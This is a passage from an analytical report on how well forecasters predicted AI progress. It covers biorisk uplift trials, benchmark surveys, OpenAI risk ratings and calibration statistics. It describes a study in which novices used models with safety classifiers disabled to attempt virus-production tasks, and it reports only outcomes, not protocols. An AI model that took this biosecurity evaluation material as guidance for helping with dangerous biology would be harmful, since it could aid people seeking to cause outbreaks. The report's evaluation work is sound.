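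Part of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the virologists' performance because of the survey's findings, so participants presumably had to guess how well the best team would do as well as how fast AI would improve. Someone who overrated the virologists would have given too late a date even if they had predicted AI progress perfectly. An institute can avoid this by measuring the human score before it asks for dates.

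### Novices in the laboratory

A model that answers virologists' questions well may still be little help to a novice in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks modeled on making a virus. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

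Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted this share for each group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts and does not mention paying forecasters for accuracy.

| Forecasters | Number | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
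| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Trial result** | | **6.6% (5 of 76)** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** |

The virologists were furthest from the result, even though they knew the work best. But the groups were small, and superforecasters' forecasts for the AI group did not differ significantly from those of the two expert groups combined ($p = 0.24$). The difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's was also not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.065$). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of draws, so that order is likely but far from certain.

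The trial's designers were even more optimistic than the forecasters, and planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. After the experiment, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth. Anyone who forecast under the original rule therefore overestimated novices by more than the table suggests.

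#### What the trial contradicts

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it is much better evidence against some of these forecasts than others. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI is about 1.4% to 12.8%. This excludes the median forecasts of 16%, 27% and 40%, so forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed.

It is less clear whether the forecasters overestimated AI's relative help. The ratios of their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 overall, by about 2 for the superforecasters, and by 1.33 for the virologists. The ratio in the trial was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three forecasts. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. At the internet group's success rate, researchers would need roughly 250 novices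 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. Among participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others ($p = 0.059$). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

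The trial also measured the help these novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could give. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI let people with limited training in the biosciences perform at or above expert level. A single forecast for both kinds of task will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

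#### Forecasts after the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%.

That narrow range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how uncertain they were about the result. With 77 people in the AI group, a result between 6% and 7.5% requires exactly five successes, which has only an 18% chance even if the true success rate is known to be 7%. A regulator who took the spread of answers as a 50% range would be far too confident.

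The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt forecasts of harm. Its forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The earlier panel's median rose to 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a troubleshooting test. The panels contained different people, but a fivefold increase in novices' success rate at real laboratory work should be stronger evidence of danger than a high test score.

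### The 2025 survey and OpenAI's risk levels

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest ran an open online survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of them followed the project on X or read its newsletter, and many were junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

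| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
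| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look good partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, which brought the overall median to 40%. If the survey had closed a month sooner, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its worst.

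Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method that predicted models' ratings from their release dates, then benchmark scores from the ratings. They forecast that the best agents in January 2026 would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Like those of the survey's respondents, their forecasts were somewhat too high on the first and much too low on the second.

Some respondents underestimated results on Cybench because they expected developers not to publish high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do. An institute can separate the two by running the test itself, or by also asking forecasters how likely the developer is to publish the result.

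#### Did OpenAI's model cross the biological threshold?

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings under the first version of its framework by the end of 2025. Of the forecasts discussed here, these are the closest to forecasts of threshold crossings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from Low to Medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would. Both ratings rose by the deadline. The Metaculus question *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* also resolved "yes", though only eight people had forecast it.

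The other two questions became hard to resolve in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version no longer tracked persuasion, so nobody could resolve the question of whether the persuasion rating would reach High. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, respondents had given a 30% chance of a rise from Medium to High. AI Digest first expected to call this question ambiguous too, because the new framework defined the category differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition.

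Whether the respondents look skilled depends on how that question is resolved. If it counts as "yes", the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 over the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If it is void, their average score over the other two is 0.14.

Epoch AI concludes that respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated how much models could help non-experts create such threats. But respondents may have judged the models' help correctly and misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be. OpenAI's classifications can be precautionary, as its treatment of GPT-5 was, and the wet-lab trial found far fewer successes with AI than its forecasters expected.

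### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked for forecasts monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many quantities, participants give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and explain their reasons. For example, the median expert's 50% quantile for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, and the panel's 25% quantile was 9%.

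The researchers used the quantiles to separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Across all questions of this kind, 49% of the total variation comes from individuals' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If variation means variance, a typical expert's own standard deviation is only about 70% of the combined one. A developer who consults one expert therefore sees too narrow a range, and could get a quite different range from another expert.

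The panel's early forecasts of benchmark scores were too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

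This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks may be partly luck, because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and each of the four previous leaders had solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. Forecasting questions about the best score so far therefore partly measure luck, and forecasters should expect records on small tests to overstate ability.

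In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

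The May result passed the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months to go. For an 8-hour horizon, the experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months from the May result, it would reach 8 hours in late October 2026, and if it doubled every seven months, by early 2027. The trend could slow, and METR's tasks may become too easy to measure an 8-hour horizon reliably, but the experts' median would be right only if the trend slowed very sharply.

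### Is there a pattern?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's practical help. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Of the eight benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament's table and the 2025 survey's table, seven were higher than forecasters expected. If the scores were independent and each was equally likely to land above or below its forecast, seven or more would land above only 3.5% of the time. But the eight scores come from two surveys, and the scores within each probably rose together. If they moved fully together, there would be only two independent results, and both would land above forecast by chance a quarter of the time. Two of the seven scores also exceeded their forecasts only slightly, RE-Bench by 0.03 and FrontierMath by 0.7 percentage points.

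Several of the most striking misses also reflect the right-censoring bias described earlier. The Olympiad, the virology test, LiveCodeBench Pro and the METR forecast all attracted attention because AI did well early, while most forecasts that overestimate progress have not resolved yet. The 2025 survey avoids this bias because all its benchmark questions closed on the same date, and its median errors were mostly modest.

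Even that survey doesn't show a uniform bias. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third among the 421 respondents, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Her revenue error also counts against the second half of the pattern, that forecasters overestimate how much AI helps in practice. The median respondent expected about half the revenue that AI companies reached, which suggests that customers found the models more useful than forecasters had expected. The evidence for overestimation comes mainly from one wet-lab trial, in which forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Virologists expected 30% of that group to succeed, so much of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

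#### Experts and superforecasters

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but worse in the wet-lab trial. Both results could occur if superforecasters tend to predict less change than experts do. That would make them less accurate when benchmark scores jump and more accurate when a trial finds little effect. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three surveys, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

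In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach the 8-hour horizon two years earlier than experts did, so their habit of predicting slower progress than experts may be weakening. An institute that hires only the kind of forecaster that did better in a past contest could therefore be choosing a bias that happened to suit that contest's questions. Asking both groups and scoring them on the same threshold questions is safer.

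### Wrong medians and bad calibration

A median can be far from the outcome even if the forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters both gave 27% as their median for novices with AI, but one gave an 80% range of 4% to 60% and the other gave 15% to 40%. The result of 5.2% is inside the first range and outside the second. The second forecaster may have been overconfident, while the first was unsure enough to allow for a result that low. A study that reports only how far off the medians were can't show which kind of forecaster was more common.

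Forecasters' ranges can show overconfidence before the questions resolve. Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) counted how many of the ranges for this question contained each possible answer. No answer fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers' 90% ranges will miss whatever happens in 2027, even though a range of 0% to 100% would have been certain to contain the answer.

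An institute can run the same check on crossing dates as soon as its evaluators have answered. If 20 evaluators give 80% ranges and no date lies in more than nine of them, at least 11 ranges will miss the actual crossing date. One question can't show that every evaluator is overconfident, because some may have been unlucky, but the same result over many questions would be hard to explain any other way. The check detects overconfidence only when evaluators disagree, so it would miss the problem if all 20 gave the same narrow range.

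### How many questions a calibration check needs

Suppose an evaluator's 80% ranges really contain the truth only 60% of the time. Over ten independent questions, the chance of at least seven hits is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{10-k} \approx 38\%.$$

If seven in ten of an evaluator's ranges contain the actual outcome, an institute might reasonably call the evaluator well calibrated. Requiring a higher share doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators whose ranges are accurate would also fail.

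| Standard for passing | Passes if ranges cover 80% | Passes if ranges cover 60% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 hits in 10 | 88% | 38% |
| At least 8 hits in 10 | 68% | 17% |
| At least 9 hits in 10 | 38% | 5% |

With 35 independent questions, the institute could flag anyone with 12 or more misses. This would catch the overconfident evaluator about 80% of the time and wrongly flag a calibrated one about 3% of the time. Checking the 10% quantile takes more questions, because outcomes below it are rare. The institute would need nearly 80 to tell, with similar reliability, whether a stated 10% quantile is really a 20% quantile. The 2022 tournament resolved 38 questions in three years, and many of those were unrelated to AI.

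These numbers also assume independence, which threshold questions mostly lack. If hits on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions estimate the hit rate only as precisely as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 35 questions are worth about 4.5. Adding more questions from the same period barely helps, because even an unlimited number would never be worth more than five.

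Adding more forecasters doesn't help much either. All 77 people who forecast the wet-lab trial were predicting the same two success rates, so although we can learn a lot from their answers about how people disagree, we can learn little about how often their ranges would contain the truth in other trials. The institute needs outcomes from different years and different kinds of test. Monthly surveys like LEAP's can build this record if they include questions that resolve within a few months and the organisers keep and score every quantile, including those from questions that turn out to be uneventful.
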